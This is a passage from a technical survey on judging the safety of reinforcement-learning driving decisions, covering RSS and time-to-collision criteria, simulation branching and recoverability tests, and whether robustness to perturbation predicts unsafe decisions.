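Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that no action can guarantee safety regardless of what other drivers do, since a car with others on all sides can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires a car to drive carefully enough never to cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else.

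For two cars in one lane, the assumed worst case is an emergency stop. The front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may even accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

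or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

For the running example, take a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the policy's car and up to 8 m/s² for the car ahead:

$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.09 + \frac{25.6^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 65 \text{ m}$$

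The actual gap is 30 m, which is dangerous according to RSS and harmless according to TTC. Both calculations are correct, but TTC assumes that both cars keep their speed, while RSS assumes that the car ahead makes an emergency stop. With these parameters, even the common two-second gap, 50 m at this speed, would be too short under RSS.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | RSS distance | Is 30 m enough? |
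|---|---|---|
| None | 65 m | No |
| The policy's car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 24 m | Yes |
| Response time of 1 second | 92 m | No |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 90 m | No |

A response time of one second is arguably right for highway-env, where the policy decides once per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because extreme caution would make normal traffic impossible. *ScenePilot* (2026) likewise attributes the conservatism of RSS to the response time and weak braking it assumes for the rear car.

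RSS prescribes a response to a situation as well as labelling it, so it can also be used to label actions. Once the gap is too small, the rear car must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or more after the response time. In the running example, IDLE and FASTER break this rule, while SLOWER complies if the controller brakes that hard.

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) uses a variant of the RSS distance to block risky choices among five similar manoeuvres. The rule blocks accelerating when the car in front is too close, braking when the car behind is too close, and changing lanes when either car in the new lane is too close. It never blocks keeping the current speed. With the 65 m computed above, it would reject FASTER but allow IDLE, even though IDLE keeps closing the gap. If another car were close behind, it would reject SLOWER as well.

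The formula itself can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that it compares only where the two cars stop, although they can collide before then. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and the policy's car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula then gives a safe distance of zero. But the policy's car is initially faster and gains about 7.6 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so it needs at least that gap. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for it, but they stress that the inputs are uncertain. Brakes wear and overheat, roads ice over, and the rear car cannot reliably determine how hard the car ahead can brake.

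Safety criteria often disagree. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 33 safety metrics, including TTC and RSS, to recordings of cars following other cars. Agreement between pairs of metrics averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The choice of criterion can therefore decide the outcome of a validation study before anyone measures robustness.

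### Branching the simulation

Unlike these criteria, branching compares the available actions directly. The tester returns the simulation to the moment of the decision, runs it forward once for each action, and compares the results. This is impossible on a real road, where the car can take only one action at each decision.

In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) kept the tested policy fixed and varied the behaviour of other drivers. In each one-second simulation, one nearby car braked at 2 m/s², held its speed or accelerated at 2 m/s², regardless of the traffic around it. The tested policy, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) to merge onto a motorway, collided in 48% of attempts when used alone. Hart and Knoll then let it drive only when none of the simulations ended in a collision, and otherwise used a conventional lane-following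 controller. The combined system had no collisions in 250 drives, and the learned policy was in control 76% of the time.

This method shows whether the policy can handle unexpected events, but not whether another action would have been better. One second is also so short that, in the running example, no action could close the 30 m gap, so every decision would pass.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, varied the tested car's behaviour instead. They ran a rule-based driving program through simulated intersections. After each collision, they rewound the simulation two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings of the program. If none avoided the crash, they handed control to a separate policy trained to choose the action with the lowest predicted chance of collision. They counted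 the crash as unavoidable only if this policy also failed.

The results depended on the traffic. Nishiyama and colleagues controlled the other cars with either 50 similar policies or 50 diverse ones, and ran 15,000 simulations for each combination:

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the path | Similar | 100 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across the path | Diverse | 153 | 15 |
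| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Diverse | 235 | 80 |

The two-second rewind also affects which collisions look unavoidable. The tested car drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds were just enough to stop from top speed. A car at 25 m/s needs 3.1 seconds to stop even when braking at 8 m/s², so the same rewind would make many more of its collisions look unavoidable.

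### The recoverability test

Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *XMind*, published in November, apply branching to individual actions in highway-env. They developed the test to give a language-model driver a memory of past dangers, but it works for any policy that chooses among the five manoeuvres. It has four steps:

1. Copy the state of the simulation just before the decision.
2. Execute each available action for one decision interval, under four traffic conditions. One leaves the traffic unchanged, and the others rescale the motion of the surrounding vehicles.
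3. Let a continuation policy drive until four seconds have passed, including the first action. Do this once with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car, and once with a policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk.
4. Call the action recoverable under a traffic condition if at least one of the two continuation policies avoids a collision.

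With all five actions available, this takes 40 short simulations per state. The final label depends on the share of traffic conditions in which both continuations crash:

$$q(a) = 1 - \frac14 \sum_{n=1}^{4} \text{Rec}(a, \xi_n)$$

$\text{Rec}(a, \xi_n)$ is 1 if action $a$ is recoverable under traffic condition $\xi_n$ and 0 otherwise. An action is recoverable overall if $q = 0$ and dangerous if $q \ge 0.5$. It is uncertain if $0 < q < 0.5$, which means that it leads to a crash in exactly one condition.

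In one stored example, with a dangerous vehicle directly ahead, LANE_RIGHT was recoverable in all four conditions. Every other action, including SLOWER, led to a collision in every test. A rule that always treats braking as safe would have mislabelled this state.

The test can be too lenient, because four seconds may not be enough for a crash to happen. Suppose a car at 25 m/s brakes at 4 m/s² towards an obstacle 75 m away. After four seconds it has covered 68 m without a collision, but it is still moving at 9 m/s and hits the obstacle one second later. The test is also lenient because a different continuation may succeed in each traffic condition, and a real driver doesn't know in advance which condition applies.

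The test can also be too strict, because a third policy might have steered around the danger even if both continuation policies crash. Adding policies can only change a label from dangerous to safe, so every dangerous label is provisional.

Guo and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that the labels are good. Their driver completed 83.3% of 90 test drives when its memory contained tested actions and 78.9% when the language model chose the recommended action by reflecting on what had happened, a difference of four drives.

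### BranchDrive

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, September 2026) collects the outcomes of different actions in CARLA into a reusable dataset, with 13 recorded futures for each of 606 driving situations. In one future, an expert controller with access to the simulator's internal data drives normally. In the other twelve, the car accelerates straight ahead, brakes, steers left or steers right, each at three strengths, for 2.5 seconds before the expert takes over again.

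Khanzada and colleagues restarted each route from the beginning with the same settings and random seed instead of copying the simulator's state, so small differences could build up before the intervention. On the test routes, 94.6% of the replays matched the original closely enough, short of their target of 98%. They kept only situations in which all twelve replays matched, because a label based on a poor match might reflect a difference in traffic instead of the action.

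The dataset records continuous outcomes such as the lowest time to collision (TTC), the smallest distance to another road user and the distance travelled. It has no validated safe or unsafe labels, and Khanzada and colleagues warn against deriving them from TTC or distance thresholds without separate validation. They left TTC blank when no other road user was on a closing course, so that nobody would mistake a missing value for a safe one.

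The choice of situations also limits what a tester can learn from the dataset. Each situation begins just before the expert reacted to a hazard, so hazards that the expert failed to recognise may be underrepresented. Those hazards could be some of the most interesting cases for a study of robustness.

### One decision, several labels

Applying branching to the running example shows how much the labels depend on the set-up. Suppose SLOWER and FASTER change the car's speed by 5 m/s, evenly over one second, and the car can then brake at up to 8 m/s². Lane changes depend on traffic in the adjacent lanes, which the example doesn't specify.

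| Action | TTC after one second | Collision if the car then keeps its speed | Avoidable by braking if the car ahead keeps its speed | Avoidable by braking if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOWER | None, gap not closing | Never | Yes | Yes |
| IDLE | 5 s | After 6 s | Yes | No |
| FASTER | 2.25 s | After 3.25 s | Yes | No |

All three actions are safe by the thresholds in *AgentDrive*. If the car keeps its new speed and the horizon is four seconds, only FASTER is unsafe. With a continuation policy that brakes when necessary, even FASTER is recoverable, since braking at 2.2 m/s² is enough to avoid the car ahead. But if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, only SLOWER avoids a collision, leaving a gap of 7.5 m.

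The final label then depends on the mix of traffic conditions. Under the rule used by Guo and colleagues, IDLE and FASTER are uncertain if the car ahead brakes hard in one of four conditions, and dangerous if it does so in two. Whether the simulated traffic is realistic depends partly on how often real drivers brake like that.

Braking strength also matters. Braking at 4 m/s², the policy's car needs 78 m to stop, but an emergency stop by the car ahead leaves it only 55 m. The policy then can't avoid the collision by changing speed, so the label changes from unsafe to unavoidable unless another lane is free.

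### Hard cases

If no action could have avoided a crash, the last decision before it was not unsafe, but an earlier one may have been. Guo and colleagues therefore search backwards from each crash for the latest state with a recoverable action. They keep that state only if another action there was dangerous, so that the choice mattered. Their search covers only the last few decisions, so it misses earlier mistakes.

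UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that the result depends on the driver model and on how the tester describes the scenario. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability that such a driver would avoid the collision. This gives more information about borderline cases, but someone must still decide how high the probability has to be for a collision to count as preventable.

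Other drivers' reactions can also hide a bad decision. Suppose the policy chooses LANE_LEFT when a car 10 m behind in that lane is travelling at 35 m/s, and its driver has to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a crash. If the simulated driver brakes that hard, neither a collision count nor the recoverability test will flag the lane change. Rerunning the scene with drivers who don't react, like those of Hart and Knoll, would expose it, as would checking the RSS distance, since the gap is far too small. However, drivers who never react also make ordinary merging in dense traffic look dangerous, so it is better to record how hard the other drivers had to brake.

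Conversely, another driver can make a good decision look bad. Nishiyama and colleagues replayed near misses, identified by a low TTC, and found many in which the tested car was already giving way to a vehicle that turned across its path without slowing down. A TTC threshold would wrongly label the decision to give way as unsafe.

When a crash follows a good decision and then a bad one, the first decision's label depends on which policy drives after it. If the tested policy continues, its later mistakes count against the first decision, which is useful for predicting whether the policy will crash. A competent substitute policy is better for judging the decision itself, but it may rescue the car from states that the tested policy couldn't handle. A tester can run both. If only the tested policy crashes, the crash was still avoidable after the first decision.

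An overcautious stop is the hardest case for most of these criteria. A car that halts on an empty stretch of motorway has no TTC to anything ahead and keeps its RSS distance. If another car hits it from behind, the rear driver is responsible under the basic RSS rule. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) excludes collisions in which another vehicle hits the tested car from the side or rear, on the grounds that the tested car could not have avoided them. This exclusion is reasonable for a car in moving traffic, but it would also excuse a crash caused by a pointless stop.

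Branching can detect the danger if the simulation includes traffic behind the car and runs long enough for that traffic to reach it. A vehicle 200 m back at 25 m/s takes eight seconds to reach the stopped car, twice the horizon of the recoverability test. Even without a collision, a tester can measure the progress lost by stopping. In BranchDrive, a rule that always braked gently scored 0.43 on a scale that gave equal weight to distance from others, progress and comfort. Choosing at random scored 0.47, and the expert scored 0.54. The low score for gentle braking partly reflects the weight on progress, so it doesn't show that the rule was dangerous. It is better to report progress separately, because a combined score doesn't show whether a car is in the way or about to crash.

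## Whether robustness separates safe decisions from unsafe ones

Once every decision has a robustness value $\rho(x)$ and a safety label, a tester can directly check the third premise, that safe decisions tolerate larger perturbations than unsafe ones. If it is true, the tester can choose a threshold $\tau$ and flag every decision with $\rho(x) < \tau$ as suspect.

In its strongest form, every unsafe decision is easier to change than every safe one, and some threshold sorts them without error. Practical use needs much less:

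$$P\big(\rho(x_{\text{unsafe}}) < \rho(x_{\text{safe}})\big) > \tfrac12$$

for one unsafe and one safe decision drawn at random. At exactly ½, robustness is as informative as a coin toss. Below ½, the unsafe decisions are the harder ones to change.

### Why unsafe decisions might be fragile

Clear situations should produce wide margins. If a lorry is standing 40 m ahead and the next lane is empty, the actions lead to very different rewards, so a well-trained network should give them very different Q-values. CROP's certificates for Pong fit this pattern, with the largest radii when every move mattered.

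Wrong decisions should also tend to have narrow margins for a statistical reason. Suppose the true value of SLOWER exceeds that of FASTER by 2, and the network's estimate of this lead has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In about 2.3% of such states, the error is large enough to put FASTER ahead, and the policy accelerates. FASTER then leads by only 0.37 on average, because errors much larger than 2 are rare. When the policy correctly brakes, SLOWER leads by 2.06 on average. If both leads shrink equally fast as the observation changes, reversing a wrong decision takes, on average, less than a fifth of the change needed to reverse a correct one.

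Unfamiliar situations may widen the margins if the network's estimates are wildly wrong, though they are often thought to narrow them further because the network has little basis for preferring one action. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) warns that a reinforcement learning policy without an explicit estimate of its uncertainty can be overconfident in such situations. If the standard deviation of the error in the same calculation is raised to 4, the policy wrongly chooses FASTER in 31% of states, with an average lead of 2.6. That is wider than the lead of a typical correct decision in familiar traffic, so a threshold tuned on familiar traffic would pass most of these mistakes as safe.

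### Stable and wrong, fragile and harmless

A policy whose network gives no weight to the inputs that describe pedestrians might choose IDLE when a pedestrian steps onto the road 20 m ahead. No error in the pedestrian's measured position would change this decision, so a solver could correctly certify it against every possible perturbation of those inputs.

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) avoids this problem by certifying safety separately from stability. It looks for the largest perturbation budget under which the policy remains safe, and sets that budget to zero if the policy is unsafe without any perturbation. The policy that ignores pedestrians would therefore score zero, no matter how stable its actions are.

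A fragile decision can also be safe. If braking and changing lane are both safe and have Q-values of 8.00 and 7.99, a tiny error can reverse their order, but the car then loses only 0.01 in reward. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) notes that some actions in reinforcement learning are much worse than others, whereas image classification typically penalises all wrong labels equally. If the Q-values are accurate, the gap between the top two is the reward the car loses by taking the second-best action, so the most fragile decisions tend to be those where switching actions loses the least reward.

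A threshold on robustness would miss the danger to the pedestrian and raise a false alarm over the lane change. The tester can reduce such false alarms by using targeted attacks to measure the distance to the nearest harmful replacement decision. This doesn't help with the pedestrian, because the original decision is already harmful.

A more basic difficulty is that a 10 m error in the measured gap gives the network the same input as a real 10 m difference, so a policy that ignores one also ignores the other. If the car must brake at a gap of 30 m and should hold its speed at 60 m, a good policy has to change its decision somewhere in between, so its robustness at 30 m cannot exceed 30 m, or 0.30 on the scale of the running example. Once a decision withstands the errors that real sensors make, extra robustness is no longer clearly an improvement, and it may mean that the policy is ignoring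 real differences that should change its decision.

### A fair test

The safety labels must come from outside the network, for instance from branching the simulation. The tester then uses the same method to measure the robustness of every labelled decision and checks how well robustness predicts the labels.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of unsafe decisions that the threshold catches against the share of safe decisions that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability in the hypothesis above, with ties counting as half. For example, three unsafe decisions might have robustness 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, and four safe ones 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15. The unsafe decision is less robust in seven of the twelve possible pairs of an unsafe and a safe decision, so the AUC is 0.58. A threshold of 0.05 catches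 two of the three unsafe decisions and flags one of the four safe ones. Catching the unsafe decision at 0.20, which could come from the policy that ignores pedestrians, would require a threshold that also flags every safe decision.

Differences in traffic can make robustness look more useful than it is. Suppose a policy makes 9,000 decisions in light traffic, all with a robustness of 0.12, and 9 of them are unsafe. It makes another 1,000 in dense traffic, all with a robustness of 0.04, and 50 of those are unsafe. Flagging every decision below 0.08 identifies 50 of the 59 unsafe decisions, or 85%, and fewer than 10% of the safe ones are flagged. But within each kind of traffic, safe and unsafe decisions have the same robustness. The threshold only separates dense traffic from light, which the tester could do by counting cars. A fair test therefore compares safe and unsafe decisions made in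 similar conditions.

The tester should choose the threshold on one set of drives and evaluate it on others. Splitting the data by decision would put nearly identical moments of the same drive into both sets. The margin of error must also account for the similarity between decisions from the same drive, as in comparisons between actions.

An evaluation must also compare robustness with predictors that take less computation. One is the gap between the two highest Q-values, which the network already computes. CLEVER-Q divides such gaps by estimates of their steepest slopes, but estimating the slopes is unnecessary if the gap alone predicts danger equally well. Other predictors to compare are the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task and time to collision, provided that time to collision was not also used to produce the labels.

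### How many alarms would be right

Unsafe decisions are rare, so even a good threshold raises mostly false alarms. Take 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are unsafe, and a threshold that catches 80% of the unsafe decisions and flags 10% of the safe ones:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms (7.5%) are correct. For half to be correct, the threshold would have to flag at most 0.8% of safe decisions while still catching 80% of unsafe ones.

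The threshold would still help an engineer find bad decisions, because reviewing flagged decisions turns up 7.5 times as many unsafe ones as reviewing the same number chosen at random. But if a car braked at every flagged decision, at 40 decisions per drive, it would brake more than four times in an average drive, nearly always unnecessarily. For certification, the main problem is the 20 unsafe decisions that the threshold did not flag, because nobody would examine them.

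### How much of the input space is unsafe

No published study appears to have fully tested in a driving simulator whether robustness separates safe decisions from unsafe ones. The closest formal studies measure how much of an input region leads to unsafe actions, and the early ones dealt with aircraft and small robots.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a rule, such as never turning left when another aircraft is close on the left. The rule defines a region of inputs and a forbidden action. Their tool, ProVe, bounds the network's outputs and splits the region into pieces where the network never picks the forbidden action and pieces where it always does. It splits the region only down to a preset precision. The violation rate is the share of the region's volume where the network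 always picks the forbidden action.

They compared six networks for aircraft collision avoidance, all of which had reached the maximum reward in training:

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The violation rate ranks the networks in the same order as the collision figures, while reward doesn't distinguish them. But the collision figures come from checking each network's advice against the correct advice in a dataset of dangerous encounters. Both measures therefore count wrong advice, so some agreement between them was likely. The comparison is also between networks, so the violation rate may still fail to identify the worse of two decisions by the same network.

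Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the real probability of failure. This holds only if the policy encounters unsafe inputs less often than their share of the input volume. That was plausible in CartPole, where 10,000 runs rarely reached the unsafe inputs, but a policy could equally well steer itself into them. They also found that robots in training looked very safe at first because they mostly stood still. Late in training, safety fell again as the robots learned shorter and riskier routes.

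Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used the same measure, which they called the adversarial rate, in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a simple grid world, they selected policies that had no collisions in 500 test episodes each. ProVe still found unsafe inputs for every policy, and between 1% and 2% of new runs that started near those inputs ended in a collision.

The effect was much larger for a wheeled robot that navigated among obstacles using laser distances. Five policies trained with PPO collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near their unsafe inputs. The other four policies collided in only 1% to 3% of runs when they started near the first policy's unsafe inputs. So the danger came from what each network had learned, not from especially difficult starting positions. A test with matched states requires this kind of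 control.

A low adversarial rate does not show that unsafe decisions are fragile, meaning that a slight perturbation would make them safe. For the first of the five robot policies, the rate was 1.4%, so unsafe decisions occupy little of the input space. But the policy has 17 inputs, and in that many dimensions a region can be wide even if its volume is small. A single cube that fills 1.4% of a 17-dimensional space spans 78% of the range of every input, compared with 12% in two dimensions. A decision at the centre of that cube would remain unsafe under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 39% of the range. The same 1.4% could also consist of many thin slivers, in which every decision would be fragile.

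The unsafe regions also moved as training continued, even between snapshots of the same policy that performed almost equally well. A threshold that worked before retraining would need another test afterwards.

### Detecting disturbed inputs

In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues report almost perfect ROC curves in highway-env, but for detecting attacks rather than unsafe decisions. They trained a PPO policy with the five usual manoeuvres and attacked it with PGD to force constant braking, constant acceleration or repeated lane changes. They then fed the network's internal activations to 11 standard anomaly detectors trained only on 500 moments of normal driving.

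For perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 3.0, the AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for every detector and attack. These perturbations are very large. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of this length must change at least nine inputs, and it can change only nine if each moves across its entire range.

A detector of this kind checks whether an input looks unusual, so it may miss an unsafe decision made on a clean input. For example, if the policy regularly follows other cars too closely, the detector will have learned close following as part of normal driving. It can also raise an alarm when the decision is safe, because some disturbed inputs lead to harmless actions.

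With the alarm set to flag 10% of normal moments, one of the detectors prevented most of the crashes that the attacks caused. The experiment ended the drive at the first alarm and assumed that the car would stop safely in an emergency lane, so stopping had no penalty. If alarms in successive moments were independent, only 1.5% of undisturbed drives would complete all 40 steps without one. The real share would be higher because successive moments resemble each other, but a car with this detector would still often stop for no reason. An attacker who disturbed only a few critical moments would also give the detector fewer chances to detect the attack.

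### Uncertainty as a rival signal

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) tested two kinds of uncertainty as warning signals. A simulated 12 m lorry had to cross a busy junction where obstacles hid part of the crossing traffic. The cars did not brake for it, which made mistakes more likely to end in collisions.

The first signal comes from a network that estimates the full distribution of future reward for each action, not only the average. In one situation, an approaching car had slowed behind another car turning off. The network estimated that the approaching car would probably turn too, so crossing at once had the highest average reward for the lorry. It also estimated a small chance of a collision, which widened the spread of outcomes for crossing. A limit on this spread makes the lorry stop before the junction if it still can.

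Hoel and colleagues varied the largest accepted standard deviation of the reward, training with five random seeds and testing each policy on 1,000 runs:

| Largest accepted standard deviation | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 4.0 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

A loose limit halves the collisions and adds only half a second per crossing. Removing the last two collisions in a thousand adds another 22 seconds per crossing.

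Some of the improvement may come from stopping more often. A run with equally frequent stops at random moments would show how much. Training the policy to avoid risk from the start also reduced collisions to 0.2%, but crossings took 45.0 seconds, compared with 39.2 seconds with the limit. The limit therefore evidently triggered stops at fairly good moments.

The second signal is disagreement among ten networks that learned from different samples of the same experience. It is meant to detect unfamiliar situations, where a single network can be confidently wrong. In training, no crossing car drove faster than 15 m/s. When Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed to 25 m/s, collisions increased sharply. A strict limit on disagreement reduced collisions almost to zero, but more runs ended with the lorry still waiting.

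These results make uncertainty a serious alternative to robustness, because they come from whole drives in which decisions had consequences in the simulator. But they don't include an ROC curve for individual decisions, so the share of stops that were necessary is unknown. Disagreement among the networks also wouldn't reveal every flaw, because if all ten ignored pedestrians, they would all output the same decision to drive on. *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the same methods, leaves open whether learned methods can guarantee safety and assumes that a separate safety layer checks every decision.

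### Predicting crashes from Q-values

SMARLA, a safety monitor from 2023, predicts crashes directly from the Q-values. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, first sort states into groups. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action $a$, they share the value of

$$\left\lceil \frac{Q(s,a)}{d} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and $d$ sets the width of the groups. With $d = 0.2$, the value used for highway driving, the five Q-values of the running example become 40, 37, 36, 25 and 20. A small change in the Q-values usually leaves the state in the same group or moves it to a neighbouring one.

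At each step, the monitor records which groups have occurred so far in the drive. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, estimates from this record the probability that the drive will end in a collision. Training it requires past drives with known outcomes. For a DQN policy in highway-env, the researchers collected 4,000 drives, 222 of which ended in a collision. On this task and two simple control problems, they report accurate predictions with few false alarms, typically about halfway through a run.

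If a policy tends to crash after giving FASTER a very high Q-value, the forest, unlike a threshold on robustness, can learn that this pattern is dangerous even when the margin is wide. It could catch some decisions that are stable but wrong, provided that similar ones caused crashes in the training data. It would be of little use for a policy that has not yet crashed in the simulator, which is the case in which robustness measurements are supposed to help.

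Zolfagharian and colleagues also predict the outcome of a drive, not the quality of a decision. All five Q-values may fall because the traffic has become dangerous, even if the policy is responding as well as it can. Unsafe cases are also more common among whole drives than among single decisions, so a larger share of alarms would be correct. With 5.6% of drives unsafe, if a monitor caught 80% of them and flagged 10% of the safe ones, 32% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 7.5% in the example above.

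### Driving on through a closed gap

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) comes closest so far to measuring stable, wrong decisions in a driving simulator. The researchers tested whether driving agents in CARLA go when a passage is wide enough and stop when it isn't. In one series of scenes, the corridor between two parked cars narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The agent's car is 1.84 m wide, and the researchers count the corridor as blocked below 2.30 m to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. Two other series require a left turn through oncoming traffic, with gaps of varying length.

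CARLA's usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. An agent can therefore gain by pushing past an obstacle. Bulat and colleagues add a measure called decision accuracy:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac12\big(\text{share of clean passes when passable} + \text{share of stops when blocked}\big)$$

In traffic, a gap counts as passable if it is usable and blocked if it is too short. An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5.

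| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy | Stops at blocked corridor | Waits when traffic gap is too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 |
| PlanT 2.0 (one of three versions) | 72.6 | 0.56 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
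| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 |

BridgeDrive has a respectable driving score of 71.8 but the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26. It never stopped at a blocked corridor, and once pushed a parked car 55 m down the road. Even when there was enough room or time to get through, it did so without contact in only 21 of 40 runs.

BridgeDrive decided to drive on at every corridor width from 3.64 m to zero, so by this measure its decision was extremely robust. TFv6 stopped attempting the corridor at about 2.82 m, so its correct decision to go at 2.90 m was only about 8 cm from changing. With three runs per width, however, the boundary could lie anywhere between 2.59 and 3.06 m. Ranking the two agents by robustness to corridor width would put BridgeDrive, the worse agent, first.

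Bulat and colleagues moved the parked cars rather than perturbing the agent's observations, so they did not measure decision robustness in the strict sense. But an agent that drives into a closed corridor is unlikely to stop for a sensor reading that only makes an open corridor look closed.

The same study shows how training can make a decision more stable but less safe. In a set of scenes with stacked cartons, a warehouse robot initially stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but passed only 11 of the 35 passable ones. After the researchers retrained it on examples from other scenes, it passed all 35 passable gaps without contact but drove into the cartons at all 15 blocked ones. Its average decision accuracy across all the warehouse scenes rose from 0.34 to 0.50, even though it no longer stopped at all.

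Bulat and colleagues do not say that any of the seven driving agents was trained by reinforcement learning. The expert follows fixed rules, TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from its demonstrations, and the researchers do not say how the other four learned. The results therefore show that stable, wrong decisions occur in current driving agents, but not how common such decisions are among policies trained by reinforcement learning. The labels also depend on the chosen safety margins. Varying them changed the order in the middle of the ranking but left the expert and TFv6 at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive at the bottom.

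### What this means for the third premise

The third premise is false as a general claim. Robustness may well correlate with safety when a policy's mistakes come from small random errors in its Q-values, but not when the policy has never learned to react to a danger. A tester who has only the robustness scores can't tell these cases apart. It is therefore reasonable to look more closely at decisions with low scores, but not to skip decisions because their scores are high.

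Existing tools could measure how strong the link between robustness and safety is for an ordinary driving policy. The recoverability test in highway-env takes 40 short simulations per state, so labelling 10,000 decisions would take 400,000 simulations. The networks are small enough for PGD attacks and, in many cases, for certified bounds. The most useful result would be the comparison with the Q-value gap, because if the gap predicts unsafe decisions just as well, there is little reason to measure robustness for this purpose.

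## From single decisions to whole drives

Decision robustness describes a single decision. A highway-env drive has 40 decisions, and each action changes what the policy observes next. To judge the whole drive, a tester needs to measure policy robustness, which is how well the policy maintains its collision rate, success rate or reward across drives under perturbation.

In the usual closed-loop test, the tester runs the policy from many starting positions without interference, repeats the drives under a disturbance, and compares the results. A drive normally counts as a success if the car reaches its goal without a collision. The success rate and the collision rate need not add up to 100%, because a car can also run out of time. A policy that stops whenever its readings look odd never collides but also never reaches its goal, so a tester should report both rates, along with the average speed.

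A worst-case claim requires the lowest success rate that any sequence of perturbations within the budget could cause. An attack covers only some of these sequences, so the success rate under attack is an upper bound on this minimum. Similarly, a successful attack on a single decision gives an upper bound on that decision's robustness.

### One changed decision in forty

Suppose sensor noise changes 0.1% of a policy's decisions. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one in a drive of 40 decisions is

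$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

In practice, changes are not independent, because successive moments of a drive resemble each other. If fragile decisions come in runs of ten that all change together, a 0.1% rate of changed decisions affects only 0.4% of drives. Whatever the pattern, the chance that a drive is affected cannot exceed 40 × 0.1% = 4%, provided that the tester measured the 0.1% on undisturbed drives. This condition is enough because the car is exactly where it would have been anyway until the first changed decision.

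If the policy chooses from a list of actions and the simulator repeats the same traffic, certificates for every decision of an undisturbed drive guarantee that no perturbation within the budget can change that drive. The guarantee ends at the first decision without a certificate. From that point, the car may enter states that the tester never recorded, where the 0.1% no longer applies.

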